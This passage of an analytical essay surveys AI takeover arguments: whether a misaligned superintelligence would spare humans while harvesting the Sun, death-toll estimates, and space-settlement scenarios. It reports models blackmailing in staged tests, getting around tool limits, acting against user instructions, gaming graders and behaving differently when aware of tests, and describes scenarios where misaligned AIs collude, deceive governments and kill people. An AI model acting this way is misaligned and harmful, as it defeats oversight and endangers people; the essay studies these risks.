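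This evidence counts against the idea that capable models inevitably turn to harmful means. It tells us less about the effects of training models for hard tasks. The improvements survived further reinforcement learning, but Kutasov and colleagues used tasks that rewarded harmlessness, so they did not test whether rewarding success at coding would undo the improvements. They say they would not expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat where training encourages cheating, and that aligning superintelligent AI remains unsolved.

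Anthropic has used these techniques on its released models since Claude Opus 4.5, which scored zero on the staged dilemmas. Some tendency to work around people evidently remained after the blackmail stopped. Claude Opus 5, a later model, is among those that got around tool limits in the October report. Later case studies from Anthropic describe leading models acting against a user's instructions, for instance to protect another model or steer a human coworker.

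Good scores may also mean less than they appear to. OpenAI notes that models' awareness of being tested has already influenced alignment test results. Højmark and colleagues saw the same problem when a model sided with users because it guessed that graders would reward this.

### From finishing tasks to accumulating

None of these experiments measured whether an AI keeps acquiring resources once extra ones are no longer useful to it. A direct test would let an agent finish a task, leave it running with access to additional computing power that could not affect its score, and record what it took. Even a clear result would leave the difficulty of expansion untested, because no experiment has involved physical industry. Building furnaces and launchers on Mercury would take years, rather than the minutes an agent may need to gain access to a server, and could fail in many more ways.

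Finding that present agents take little more than they need would not be very reassuring either. They have little use for a surplus, because they have fixed budgets and usually stop running when they submit their work. An AI that ran for decades would have more use for one.

The distinction between finishing tasks and accumulating resources also protects people less when a task, unlike passing a test, has no end point. An AI that oversteps limits only to complete its work, and has no desire for resources of its own, could still expand without limit if someone asked it to make a company as profitable as possible or to find as many scientific results as possible.

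## Arguments about cost: whether an AI that expanded would leave people alive

An AI that wanted most of the Sun's energy might still leave Earth alone, because Earth makes up only about 0.2 percent of the mass of the planets and intercepts only one part in 2.2 billion of the sunlight. Some people who want AI developed as fast as possible conclude that a superintelligence would go elsewhere for its resources, whether or not it cared about anyone.

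Yudkowsky wrote his 2024 essay on sunlight against this argument. He takes the fortune of the billionaire Bernard Arnault as $170 billion and works out what the same share of it would be:

4.54 × 10⁻¹⁰ × $170 billion = $77.18.

The billionaire Bernard Arnault could easily send a stranger $77, but no stranger should count on it, because being rich does not give him a reason to do so. An AI would likewise need a reason to leave Earth its sunlight, since doing so would give it slightly less energy for everything else it wanted.

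The price depends on how the AI spares people. On the same scale, 800 gigawatts to feed eight billion people would cost Arnault about 0.04 cents, lamps for the whole Earth about $460, and simply leaving a hole in a swarm at Mercury's distance about $2.4 million. He could afford any of these, so Yudkowsky's point applies to all of them.

If Anyone Builds It gives a more everyday example. You could keep a pile of forty-one stones in your house with almost no effort, but you almost certainly don't. Most people also don't put out sugar for the nearest anthill. An AI would use 800 gigawatts to keep people alive only if it preferred that to everything else it could do with the power.

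Several readers of Yudkowsky's essay thought the billionaire was a poor example. One estimated that Arnault has given about $100 million to charity, which is more than a million times $77. Another pointed out that people would be asking to keep something they already have, not to receive a gift. In this version, you own a company that earns $77 a year, Arnault seizes it and builds it into a $170 billion business, and you ask him to keep paying you the $77 so that you don't starve. Many people who would ignore a stranger's letter asking for money would agree to that.

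This objection improves the analogy, but it helps only if the AI distinguishes between taking something and not giving it. An AI that learned from human writing might, since people often make that distinction. An AI that cared only about how much energy it ended up with would treat the two as the same.

### Why trade would not protect people

People might hope to earn their sunlight by working for the AI. Economists have known since David Ricardo that two parties can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything. Suppose that in an hour an AI can make 1,000 machine parts or carry out 1,000 inspections, while a person can make one part or carry out two inspections. The AI gives up one part for each inspection it does, while the person gives up only half a part. If the AI gives the person 1.5 parts for two inspections, the person ends the hour with 1.5 parts instead of one,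 and the AI gains half a part because it can make two parts in the time it saves.

Ricardo's result shows that two parties do better by trading than by not trading, provided both go on existing, but it does not compare trade with theft. If the AI could make five parts an hour from the land and light that keep the person alive, taking that land and light would gain it five parts and lose it only the half part it saved by trading. Yudkowsky gives the example of horses, which owners could send to the glue factory after cars arrived, because a horse's work did not always pay for its hay.

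The real quantities would probably be far more lopsided. The sunlight reaching Earth amounts to about 21 million watts for each of its eight billion people. If an AI turned a third of one person's share into electricity, and its computers were only as efficient as a human brain, which uses about 20 watts, it could run 350,000 minds. Even the 100 watts that a human body needs would run five of them.

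Matthew Barnett replied to Yudkowsky that theft has costs too. The United States could easily occupy Costa Rica but has no reason to, because it would spend more than it gained. Barnett expects that AIs could likewise find it cheaper to get rich within existing law than to fight people for what they own. This protects people only if they can make theft expensive. Others replied that a superintelligence with advanced nanotechnology could kill everyone at almost no cost. The computer scientist Wei Dai added that once AIs produced everything, they would only have to agree among themselves to stop supporting people, and he doubted that superintelligences would find this hard.

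### Taking Earth as well

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares argues that an indifferent AI could take both the Sun and Earth rather than choose between them. It would burn living things for fuel as long as they yielded more energy than it took to gather them. Soares recalls, without having checked the figure for years, that burning a square meter of the living world yields about ten times as much energy as collecting a day's sunlight on it. Even if that were true of Earth's whole surface, all living things together would hold only as much energy as the Sun emits in 0.0004 seconds. The fuel might matter to an AI whose industry was still on Earth, but hardly at all to one with a Dyson swarm.

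His other reason is that people who had built one superintelligence could build a second, which might threaten the first, and that killing people might be easier than watching them forever. Carl Shulman, who also writes about AI risk, answered that guarding people would take few resources, because an AI could assign several superintelligent guards to each person without using much more energy than the person's body does.

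### The case for slight caring

Paul Christiano, who pioneered methods for training AI on human feedback, replied to Soares's post with the best-known argument for some optimism. He thinks an AI might care nothing for people and kill them for their resources, but he objects to treating this as nearly certain. He estimates that killing people would increase an AI's resources by only a billionth to a trillionth, so even a very weak preference for their survival could outweigh the gain.

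People have many preferences that they would spend a trillionth of their resources to satisfy. A trillionth of what humanity produces is about $100 a year, and Christiano notes that human societies would spend far more than that on preserving the environment, helping aliens, or respecting gods they are fairly sure do not exist. He estimates that people would devote more than a millionth of their resources to protecting the wishes of weaker creatures, although evolution was not designed to make them kind.

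Yudkowsky attributes human kindness to accidents, such as our need to trade favors and our habit of understanding others through empathy, and expects AI to have missed nearly all of them. Christiano replies that a long list of separate causes makes kindness look less like a fluke. AI also has its own causes of kindness, since it learns to imitate people and developers reward it for treating people well. One kind species is weak evidence about minds in general, but it is enough to make near-certainty in either direction seem unreasonable.

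Christiano puts the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions at about 50 percent. He thinks the most likely causes are wars between AIs, in which a lead of a few days could be decisive, and takeovers by AIs too weak to control people without killing many of them. An AI might also have some other plan for Earth, such as turning it into a data center.

### What a delay costs

Christiano expects that sparing people would mainly delay an AI. Industry that grew as fast as possible would make Earth unlivable long before a swarm blocked the sunlight, so an AI that wanted people to survive would have to limit that growth. He guesses that the delay would be about a month. Even a month matters to an AI that wants to reach other galaxies, because the expansion of the universe keeps carrying them out of range.

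Ord (2021) calculated in *The Edges of Our Universe* that the region anything leaving Earth could ever affect shrinks by about one part in 5 billion each year. The region contains about 20 billion galaxies, and about three leave it each year. Leaving Earth a million years later would put 0.02 percent of them out of reach, and leaving a billion years later would put about 20 percent out of reach. These percentages are nearly the same for any travel speed above 2 percent of the speed of light. They depend on cosmic expansion continuing to accelerate, as the standard model of cosmology predicts.

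A year's delay loses one part in 5 billion of all the reachable galaxies. That fraction is a little under half of Earth's share of the sunlight, but the delay loses far more because the fraction applies to all those galaxies rather than to one star. The table uses Ord's rounded figures and assumes 100 billion stars per galaxy.

| What the AI gives up | Stars lost | Share of everything within reach |
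| --- | --- | --- |
| Earth's sunlight, for good | less than a billionth of one star | 1 part in 4 × 10³⁰ |
| One day | 800 million | 1 part in 2 trillion |
| One month | 25 billion | 1 part in 60 billion |
| One year | 300 billion | 1 part in 5 billion |

Leaving Earth its sunlight would also slow the launches, but would add only about ten microseconds to the six hours in Armstrong and Sandberg's plan. Christiano's range of a trillionth to a billionth corresponds to a delay of two days to five years.

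Ord concluded from these numbers that human civilization has no need to rush, since a year's wait is worthwhile if it improves the chance of success by one part in 5 billion. The same arithmetic could give an AI a reason to kill people. If letting them live carried even a one-in-a-billion risk of a rival superintelligence taking everything, killing them would be worth as much to the AI as a five-year head start. Christiano thinks a fairly advanced AI could reduce that risk to well below one in a billion using much less than a trillionth of its resources. If he is right, people's survival would depend on the AI's weak preferences, which nobody knows how to predict.

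### Whether slight caring would be enough

Soares doubts that an AI would end up with the right weak preference. He thinks making an AI care about people even a tiny bit, in a way that lasts as it grows more capable, is almost as hard as aligning it fully. In an exchange with Christiano, he argued that few of the many ways of caring about weaker creatures leave them alive and well. An AI might grant people whatever they wished for and let them ruin themselves, or it might find something close to helping people that it liked better. Soares said he might pay $5 to satisfy the preferences of all fish, but not if the same $5 could help the fish develop into beings that understood friendship.

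Christiano answered that ordinary kindness includes noticing when the recipients object, and people would certainly object to dying. This seems right about human kindness, but the dispute is over whether an AI's kindness would include noticing objections. Soares conceded at least a one-in-a-thousand chance that a misaligned AI would keep people alive and change them to suit itself.

A second problem is that an AI could care about people in the right way and still not give up enough to keep them alive. Suppose it values each star it reaches at 1 and humanity's survival at 1 million. It would prefer a universe with people to an otherwise identical one without them. But if saving them meant waiting a month, it would lose 25 billion stars, so it would not wait. An AI that valued humanity's survival at a billionth of everything within reach would wait up to five years.

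Arguments that an AI would spare people because doing so would take few resources assume the second kind of caring. Ryan Greenblatt, who helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, defends that assumption by pointing out that even people who try to do the most good overall probably would not kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy. The critics answer that this is true of people, but that systems trained to maximize a reward might weigh things differently.

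### Estimates of the death toll

In 2025 Greenblatt gave rough probabilities for these possibilities in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. He calls the notes low-effort and the subject very speculative. For all the figures, he assumes that misaligned AIs have already seized effectively all power.

| Cause of death | Chance that everyone dies | Wider toll |
| --- | --- | --- |
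| Industrial expansion | 15 percent | 25 percent chance that a large share of people die; about 30 percent of people die on average |
| The AI wants people dead, or alters them against their will | 4 percent | 8 percent chance of many deaths |
| The takeover itself | 5 percent | about 25 percent of people die on average, if industry has not killed everyone |
| All causes | about 25 percent | about 50 percent of people die on average |

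The first row depends on how likely the AI is to have a motive for sparing people. Greenblatt gives an 85 percent chance that it would have at least a slight motive, and a 20 percent chance that a slight motive would not be enough. Multiplying 0.85 by 0.8 gives roughly a 70 percent chance that people survive the industrial expansion. He raises this to about 75 percent because the AI might care more strongly or might not want to expand quickly. A slight motive could fail if the AI were impatient, if several AIs were racing one another, or if the AI never got around to such a small priority.

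The 85 percent is a guess, and the result depends heavily on it. One reader of Greenblatt's notes put the chance that the AI would care even slightly about people at no more than 10 to 15 percent. Using 12.5 percent instead of 85 in the same multiplication lowers people's estimated chance of surviving the expansion to 10 percent.

In these estimates, people can survive without a living Earth. Greenblatt thinks an AI with only a very slight motive to keep people alive might boil the oceans and keep people in shelters, or scan their brains and run the scans on computers. He estimates that preserving Earth would take probably less than a billionth of the AI's resources, and that keeping people only as scans would take perhaps a trillionth. He counts a scan as a death unless the person agreed to it or would accept it on reflection.

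In 2026 John Clark Levin criticized the middle of Greenblatt's range. He expects either few deaths or nearly total extermination, because people who saw the oceans about to boil would fight, and would either defeat the AI early or give it a reason to kill them all. Defenses also tend to keep deaths low until they collapse, as hospitals do in a pandemic and armies do in a war. Levin compares this to airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody, while about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board.

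The comparison with airliners is loose, as Levin says, because no one chooses the victims of a crash. The point about resistance is better, because it would be hard to kill billions of people by accident without the rest noticing. But an AI that moved people into shelters first might avoid resistance.

Levin's own forecast has three parts:

- a 29 percent chance that AI kills everyone or leaves only a tiny fraction of people alive in something like a zoo
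- an 8 percent chance that it kills between 1 and 99 percent of people
- a 63 percent chance that it kills fewer than 1 percent.

Levin calculates from this that about 89 percent of people would die if AI took over. The figure follows if only the first two outcomes count as takeovers and about half of people die in the second: (29 + 4) / 37 = 89 percent. But some of the remaining 63 percentage points could be takeovers that killed almost nobody. If ten of those points were, the figure would fall to about 70 percent. Levin and Greenblatt may therefore differ partly because they disagree about how likely a nearly bloodless takeover is. Greenblatt thinks it quite possible, because human coups are often surprisingly bloodless and mass killing could provoke stronger resistance. However, an AI might not need living subjects, as coup leaders usually do.

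### Outcomes worse than indifference

Wei Dai raised a different objection to Christiano's hope. If a misaligned AI might devote a trillionth of its resources to respecting weaker beings, it might also devote a trillionth to some other vaguely human desire, such as enjoying an enemy's suffering or exercising arbitrary power. For a superintelligence, that share could be enough for a great deal of cruelty. Wei Dai thought that, from a purely selfish point of view, he might prefer that such an AI killed everyone.

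Christiano replied that he had been arguing only against the claim that an AI would be indifferent, and had set spite aside. If Anyone Builds It also warns, in a footnote, that an AI with preferences involving humans would probably not treat them well. Greenblatt considers active hostility unlikely, but says an AI might hurt people, or threaten to, as a way to pressure another power that cared about them.

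An AI learns about both cruelty and kindness from human writing. Developers reward kindness and penalize cruelty, which is some reason to expect more kindness, but nobody has shown that their methods work on a superintelligence. Even if an AI took a slight interest in people, it might treat them in ways they would not want.

### Sparing people to seem trustworthy

An AI indifferent to people might still spare them for the sake of its reputation. A commenter on *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, an essay about people's likely place in a world run by AI, suggests that such an AI might want to prove itself trustworthy to aliens, to its own future versions, or to whoever is running the simulation, if it is in one. The futurist Alexey Turchin compares humanity to an inherited work of art that the owner does not care for. Storing it costs a dollar a year, but a buyer may turn up, and people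 who hear that the owner threw it out may not trust him with their own art.

Sparing people could be worthwhile for the AI even if such a meeting is very unlikely. Suppose sparing them delays the AI by a month, which loses it one part in 60 billion of the resources it could reach, and the chance of meeting a power that would reward it for doing so is one in a million. The expected gain exceeds the loss if the reward is worth more than one part in 60,000 of those resources.

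Soares finds this unconvincing because distant powers could care about many things, and he sees no reason why they would pay for humans in particular. An AI that did expect buyers could also store and sell scans of people's brains, which most people would call being killed. Another critic objected that people would be too weak to bargain with a superintelligence, so its treatment of them would reveal little about how it treated equals. These are good reasons to doubt that reputation would reliably protect people. But they do not show that reputation has no value to an AI, and sparing people could take so few resources that even a very small value would matter.

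### Survival without a share of space

Most of these arguments, even if they succeed, show only that people would survive. Greenblatt writes that people would be disempowered even if a takeover killed nobody, and Soares expects that they would at best live like zoo animals.

*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* argues that if companies build advanced AI soon, a likely outcome is that AIs will value people slightly, leave them alive with a tiny share of resources, and take nearly all of the roughly 4 billion reachable galaxies (a figure from Armstrong and Sandberg). Life on that share could be very good, because a superintelligence could manage it superbly with little effort. But skill could not make up for the lack of matter and energy, which would limit how many people can live, how far their minds can grow and how long their civilization can last.

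The "billionth" in arguments about mercy can easily mislead. A billionth of 4 billion galaxies is four galaxies, with some 400 billion stars. If an AI accepted the delay that lost it those galaxies, they would pass out of everyone's reach, so people would not receive them either. People would have Earth and its sunlight. That sunlight is less than a billionth of the Sun's output but about 9,000 times people's present energy supply, though Earth would overheat long before they could use most of it.

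According to the essay, people's chance of a larger share depends on the period before AIs have an overwhelming advantage. It argues for a lasting pause on creating rival AIs, and suggests people might then reach superintelligence in as little as 1,000 years. At Ord's rate, waiting that long would mean losing one part in 5 million of the reachable universe, while people would lose nearly all of it if they were disempowered. This argument is strong for anyone who gives great weight to the distant future, but weaker for people alive now, who might miss cures and longer lives that AI could have brought them.

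## Scenarios of settlement: what AI could do for people in space, and whether expansion is worth having

People can use a share of space only if they can live there, and nobody has yet spent more than two weeks beyond low Earth orbit. Richards, Cernev and colleagues (2023), in *Safely advancing a spacefaring humanity with artificial intelligence*, listed ways AI might help. AI still had a modest role in spaceflight when they wrote. Software on the Curiosity rover chose rocks to study, and other programs planned missions or sorted telescope data. They expected AI to go on to design rockets, monitor air and water systems, and direct robots that build settlements. This would help much more with some obstacles than others, because the difficulty comes partly from the labor required and partly from physical limits.

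### Launch

Putting a kilogram into low Earth orbit takes about 33 megajoules, or about a dollar's worth of grid electricity. A rocket uses perhaps 15 times as much energy because it also lifts its own fuel, but energy still accounts for little of the $1,400 per kilogram that Shubov quoted for 2020. Most of the price is for labor and hardware, and robots that build and service rockets could lower it a lot.

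Even cheap launches would not empty the Earth. The world's population grows by about 70 million a year, so just holding it level would take about 1,900 launches a day with 100 passengers each. Nearly everyone who lived in space would therefore have to be born there.

People are also harder to launch than freight because they can stand less acceleration. A magnetic launcher on the Moon could bring freight to escape speed along a track less than 300 meters long, if the freight can stand 1,000 times Earth's gravity. Passengers who can stand three times Earth's gravity need a track of about 96 kilometers, which an AI could build but not shorten.

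### Air, food and radiation

A person needs about 5 kg of oxygen, food and drinking water a day. For a Mars trip of two and a half years, that is more than 4 tons per person without recycling. The International Space Station recovers about 98 percent of its water but still gets nearly all its food from Earth.

Centauri Dreams' *Building an Interstellar Philosophy* (2025) compares the ecological footprint of a person in an industrialized country, 3 to 10 hectares, with the whole Space Station, which has about the internal volume of a Boeing 747. The footprint overstates the area a person would need in space, though, because it includes land for timber and for absorbing carbon dioxide from fuel. Crops turn roughly 1 percent of the light they receive into food, so supplying the 100 watts of food energy a person needs takes about 10 kilowatts of light. Under strong lamps, that means some 40 square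 meters of plants. At Earth's distance from the Sun, a collector of little more than 7 square meters receives that much light.

Keeping such a small system stable is harder than powering it. In 1991 eight people sealed themselves inside Biosphere 2, a glass enclosure in Arizona with its own farm and forest. Microbes in the rich soil consumed so much oxygen that it fell from 21 percent of the air to about 14 percent over 16 months, and the managers had to pump more in. A spacecraft crew would have much less time to respond to a failure. With 130 cubic meters of air per person, roughly what the International Space Station has, carbon dioxide would reach 3 percent about a week after the scrubbers failed.

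Richards and colleagues describe how AI could help people live in space, with simulations that test food systems quickly and assistants that diagnose faults in air and water equipment. But a simulated ecosystem has to match a real one, and problems with real crops and soils take seasons to appear.

Protecting people from radiation in space is mostly a matter of putting enough mass around them. The Curiosity rover measured about 1.8 millisieverts a day on its way to Mars and about 0.7 on the surface. A crew that spent a year in transit and 500 days on Mars would receive about 1,000 millisieverts, which exceeds NASA's career limit of 600. Thin shielding helps little, because cosmic rays that hit it produce showers of secondary particles. Earth's atmosphere provides 10 tons of air above each square meter of ground, and designers of large habitats in the 1970s planned on about 4.5 tons of soil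 or slag per square meter.

For a cabin 10 meters across, that comes to 1,400 tons, or $2 billion at Shubov's launch price. A sphere 200 meters across needs 400 times as much shielding but holds 8,000 times as much air, so it needs only a twentieth as much shielding per cubic meter. Robots that dug the material from the Moon or an asteroid would make shielding cheap, but its mass would still be a problem for anything that has to move.

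Settlers would depend on the AI for breathable air, which worries Richards and colleagues. In one of their examples, a maintenance system learns to cut costs, ignores wear on the equipment and kills its passengers. They want people to keep firm control of any AI that runs vital equipment. On Mars, those people would have to be the settlers, since a message from Earth takes between 3 and 22 minutes to arrive. But settlers with a week of air could not easily switch off the AI that cleans it, so a colony could lose control of its own affairs even if everyone in it were healthy and comfortable.

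### Building before people arrive

Robots help most when they can finish their work before people arrive. They could dig, weld, fill a habitat with air and grow crops in it for ten years before the first family moved in. This would test the worst unknowns of life support while putting only plants at risk.

A habitat can simulate gravity by rotating. If it has radius r and turns at angular speed ω, its inhabitants feel an acceleration of ω²r, so a habitat that turns twice a minute needs a radius of about 224 meters to match Earth's gravity. That would be a large structure, but an ordinary one for self-replicating industry.

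Turning Mars into a second Earth would take 27 tons of gas over each square meter of its surface to reach Earth's air pressure, because Martian gravity is weak. That is six times the mass of the habitat shielding. Producing the oxygen alone from carbon dioxide would take about 10²⁵ joules, as much energy as Mars receives from sunlight in 15 years. Plants, at 1 percent efficiency, would need about 1,500 years. A swarm around the Sun could supply the energy in hours, but if a large fraction were lost as heat that quickly, it would overheat the surface, so even a superintelligence would probably need decades.

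Nobody has conceived or raised a child in low gravity, and even a superintelligent AI could not make a full test of whether this is safe any shorter than a childhood. An AI might avoid the problem by designing habitats that rotate to simulate Earth's gravity, which seems the safer plan.

### Journeys longer than a life

Proxima Centauri, the nearest star after the Sun, is 4.2 light-years away. The table is for a ship that delivers 10,000 tons there. As in Armstrong and Sandberg's design, a launcher accelerates the ship and a fusion rocket stops it. The rocket's exhaust speed is also the same as in their design.

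| Cruising speed | Travel time | Launch mass per ton delivered | Launch energy, in years of humanity's present supply | Launcher length at three times Earth's gravity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% of light | 424 years | 1.1 tons | 1 month | the distance from Earth to the Sun |
| 10% of light | 42 years | 3.3 tons | 25 years | 100 times that distance |
| 50% of light | 8.5 years | 690 tons | 160,000 years | 3,200 times that distance |

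A Dyson swarm would easily supply the energy, since the figure in the last row equals a quarter of a second of the Sun's output. The launcher is the harder problem, because a short one would accelerate too fast for living passengers. Ships for people would need their own engines or a beam that pushed them gently for weeks.

At the slower speeds, a ship could carry generations of families or passengers who sleep through the journey. Richards and colleagues suggest that AI could watch the sleepers' vital signs. A ship could also carry frozen embryos for machines to raise on arrival, which would save mass but leave the first generation without parents. If AI cured aging, the people who set out might live through a journey of 42 years, or even 424. The remaining difficulty on the longer journey would be keeping a small society sane and its machinery working for four centuries.

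### Who goes, and on whose terms

Whether an AI would do any of this for people can be explored through scenarios but not calculated. The best-known scenario is AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in 2025. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and a Chinese rival until the story splits into two endings.

In the ending where OpenBrain races ahead, American and Chinese AIs, both misaligned, agree to replace themselves with a joint successor. In mid-2030 it finds people in the way of its factories and kills almost all of them at once. Its robots spread through the solar system, and by 2035 they have turned trillions of tons of planetary material into rings of satellites around the Sun. People survive only as brain scans in storage. (A trillion tons of the lightest possible film, at Mercury's distance, would catch about one part in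 34,000 of the Sun's light. The rings would be an early stage of a Dyson swarm, though already worth some 600 million times humanity's energy supply.)

In the other ending, OpenBrain slows down and builds an AI that is loyal to a committee of company leaders and officials. The Chinese AI, still misaligned, secretly offers it a bargain in which the American AI gets property rights to most of the resources in space and the Chinese AI gets the rest. The White House learns the real terms, but the Chinese government and the public see only a decoy treaty. Rockets start launching around 2030, and people settle the solar system.

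People go to space in one ending and machines in the other, but very few people choose the terms in either. A footnote to the happier ending lists how to divide space as one of the questions society must still decide together, although the two AIs have already divided it by then.

A scenario like this can show that a chain of events is coherent, and writing one exposes missing steps, but it cannot show that the chain is likely. If a story has 20 steps and each has a 90 percent chance of following from the one before, the whole story has a 12 percent chance of happening. Details can also mislead. Romeo Dean, one of the co-authors, later wrote *A 2032 Takeoff Story* (2025) in three days. In it, America loses control of its AI while China keeps control of a different one. Dean warns that this does not show which country is more careful. The Chinese AI in the story is easier to control because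 it develops more slowly.

| Scenario | Who goes to space | Who sets the terms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *AI 2027*, race ending | machines only | a misaligned AI |
| *AI 2027*, slowdown ending | people and AIs | a small committee's AI, in a deal with a misaligned one |
| *A 2032 Takeoff Story*, fast branch | machines; people stay on Earth for about a century, until the AI takes that too | a misaligned AI that was once fond of people |
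| *A 2032 Takeoff Story*, slow branch | mostly China, which keeps 95 percent of the galaxies and gives away the rest | the Chinese leadership |

In April 2026, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. A few months later, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) judged that events were moving at 70 to 90 percent of the scenario's pace. It also listed failed predictions, such as a national consolidation of AI projects in China that had not happened. This is a respectable record for a software forecast, but it lends little support to the parts about space, which come later and depend on factories that nobody has built.

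AI Futures Project presents its next scenario, *AI 2040*, as "a recommendation, not a prediction". In the scenario, the United States and China jointly hold AI back at about the level of the best human experts, use it to work on alignment, and allow superintelligence only in 2040. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a co-author of the earlier scenario, the superintelligences then plan the future among the stars in consultation with human governments. The team moved the question of who gets which galaxies to an epilogue because they feared it would put off readers in Washington. *Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality* objects that the epilogue lets people sell their claims, which would leave the rich with most of space permanently.

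### Whether machines count as humanity's expansion

Machines would go first in all of these futures. A 10,000-ton ship weighs about 330 million times as much as Armstrong and Sandberg's 30-gram replicator, which also needs no air. Richards and colleagues doubt that a mature space economy would involve astronauts, except perhaps as "cybernetically enhanced humans" working alongside robots. If machines prepared a place and people followed, humanity would clearly have expanded into space. The dispute is over whether that would still be true if people never followed.

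The roboticist Hans Moravec made the classic case for machines succeeding humanity in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. He regarded intelligent machines as humanity's offspring, which would work for people for a time and then go their own way while humanity faded away. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued in a 2023 talk called "AI Succession" that people should prepare for such a handover rather than resist it. The physicist Max Tegmark recalls Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, defending digital life as the natural next step in cosmic evolution. On this view, the murders in the race ending of *AI 2027* are objectionable, but a universe run by machines is not a loss in itself.

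The comparison with children is weaker than it sounds. Children inherit much of their parents' nature and usually grow up among people who can correct them, whereas an AI gets its goals from training, and developers cannot yet check what those goals are. Bostrom has raised the further possibility of a technologically advanced civilization in which nobody is conscious. Nothing that happened in it would matter to anyone. Defenders of succession can fairly reply that they mean only conscious machines with admirable values, but nobody can yet verify that a machine has either. Those values would also have to last. In Dean's fast branch, the AI starts out fond of people but gradually stops caring about them over a century.

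Uploaded people, whose minds would run on computers, are the usual compromise between sending humans and sending machines. In the procedure Moravec described, a robot surgeon scans a thin layer of the patient's brain and writes a program that imitates it. The patient, still awake, switches between the layer and the program until satisfied that they feel the same. The surgeon then removes that layer and repeats the process with the next, until the brain is gone and a computer is running the mind. Philosophers disagree about whether the patient has survived or has died and been replaced by an accurate copy.

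Uploading people's minds to computers would have enormous advantages for space travel. An upload that ran on the 20 watts of a human brain would use a five-hundredth of the light it takes to grow one person's food. Machines could build a computer at another star, and the settlers could then be sent there as a radio or laser signal, which travels at the speed of light and needs no launch track. But uploading also makes it easy to copy people, and *AI 2027* leaves open whether anyone should be free to make as many copies as they like. In its race ending, the dead have all had their brains scanned, but a scan doesn't count for much if no one runs it.

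There is little evidence on what most people think of being succeeded by machines. In 2023, in the largest survey of AI researchers, AI Impacts asked 2,778 respondents how likely a very bad outcome such as extinction was, and the median answer was 5 percent. It did not ask whether they would mind if good machines took over. In a more relevant 2019 study, the psychologists Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber asked members of the public to compare a catastrophe that kills 80 percent of people with one that kills everyone. Most did not think the step from 80 to 100 percent was the worst part, but most did once they were told that the survivors' descendants would have a long and excellent future. So people can care about a future they will not see, but it is unknown whether they would feel the same about machine descendants.

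### Whether speed matters

The strongest claim for settlement comes from Bostrom's 2003 paper "Astronomical Waste". He estimated that if computers can run minds, the local supercluster of galaxies could support about 10³⁸ human lives per century, so each century of delay loses that many. Ćirković's "Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity" gives 10⁴⁶ as a better estimate.

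Bostrom concluded that preventing extinction matters more than settling space quickly, even though numbers like these seem to favor haste. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of some decades would lose a tiny fraction of what is possible, while extinction would lose all of it. He calculated that cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. At Ord's rate of loss, the same cut would be worth a delay of 50 million years.

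The result depends on counting people who do not yet exist. About 62 million of the world's 8.2 billion people, or 0.76 percent, die each year. If only people alive today count, and superintelligence would end death, then a year's delay is worthwhile only if it lowers the risk that everyone dies by at least 0.76 percentage points. A reduction of one percentage point would justify a delay of about 16 months. Bostrom noted in the same paper that speed matters more on a view of this kind.

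The two views differ on what an AI would have to do to help. Bostrom's utilitarian would see almost no value in an AI bringing the first starship forward by a century, but would think that making extinction slightly less likely did more good than all the doctors in history. Someone who cares about people now living would value the AI for the cures and might not care about the starship.

### Whether settlement would bring war

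Both views assume that settling space is good if it goes ahead safely. Daniel Deudney, a political scientist, denied this in *Dark Skies* (2020), arguing that large-scale expansion would make catastrophe more likely. A spacecraft that can push an asteroid away from Earth can also push one toward it, and independent colonies would have the means to do this and eventually a motive. In Deudney's view, people should give up on colonizing space and use it to look after the Earth.

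The philosopher Émile Torres reached a similar conclusion in 2018, drawing on Thomas Hobbes's view that people without a common government live in constant fear of one another. Torres argued that settlers would spread out and evolve into many species with different minds and beliefs, and that no government could police them across such distances. Each species would have reason to fear the others and perhaps to strike first, which might cause more suffering than Earth could ever hold.

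Ćirković called this the best argument against settlement but disputed nearly every step of it. He pointed out that the distances vary too much to treat alike. Messages take minutes or hours to cross the solar system. Between neighboring stars they take years or decades, which is not much worse than the delays ancient empires lived with. Government becomes hopeless only at distances of thousands of light-years. He also thought that interstellar war would seldom be worth fighting, because defenders would see an attack coming and could destroy whatever the attackers wanted, and billions of unclaimed stars would be easier to take. A weapon that destroyed the Milky Way by scattering its stars would need as much energy as converting the entire mass of more than 3,000 Suns would release.

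Ćirković's points about war for plunder are good, but he is less convincing when he says that posthuman societies would be peaceful because aggression is a leftover of natural selection. Omohundro and Bostrom gave reasons for an AI to seize resources that have nothing to do with evolution. Ćirković also relies on selection himself a few pages later, when he argues that an agent devoted to making spaceships would defeat one devoted to making paperclips, leave more descendants and fill the universe with its values. If that is right, selection would still operate in space, and it would favor whoever expanded hardest.

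Ćirković also argues that humanity will eventually die out if it stays on Earth. He cites a traditional estimate that the chance of an asteroid impact ending humanity is 10⁻⁸ a year. At that rate, about ten such impacts would be expected over a billion years, but the chance of one in the next century is only one in a million. Natural disasters therefore give humanity a reason to settle space eventually but little reason to hurry.

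Whether settling space makes humanity safer in the long run depends largely on whether disasters stay local. If ten isolated settlements each have a 10 percent chance of dying out in a century, the chance that all ten do is one in 10 billion. But if any settlement could cause a disaster that destroys all the others, adding settlements increases the danger. If 100 billion settled systems each have a one in 100 billion chance per century of setting off a catastrophe that nobody can contain, the chance of at least one in a given century is 63 percent. The usual example is vacuum decay, a change in the state of empty space that would spread at the speed of light and destroy all matter. Ćirković dismisses it as speculation, and physics may well forbid it.

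Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) takes this danger seriously even assuming that defense is easy and colonies leave one another alone. A peaceful galaxy still could not stop one colony from triggering a universal disaster, torturing vast numbers of minds, or burning up stars in a race to claim more of them. Punishment would come too late, because news of a crime in the Andromeda galaxy would take more than 2 million years to reach us.

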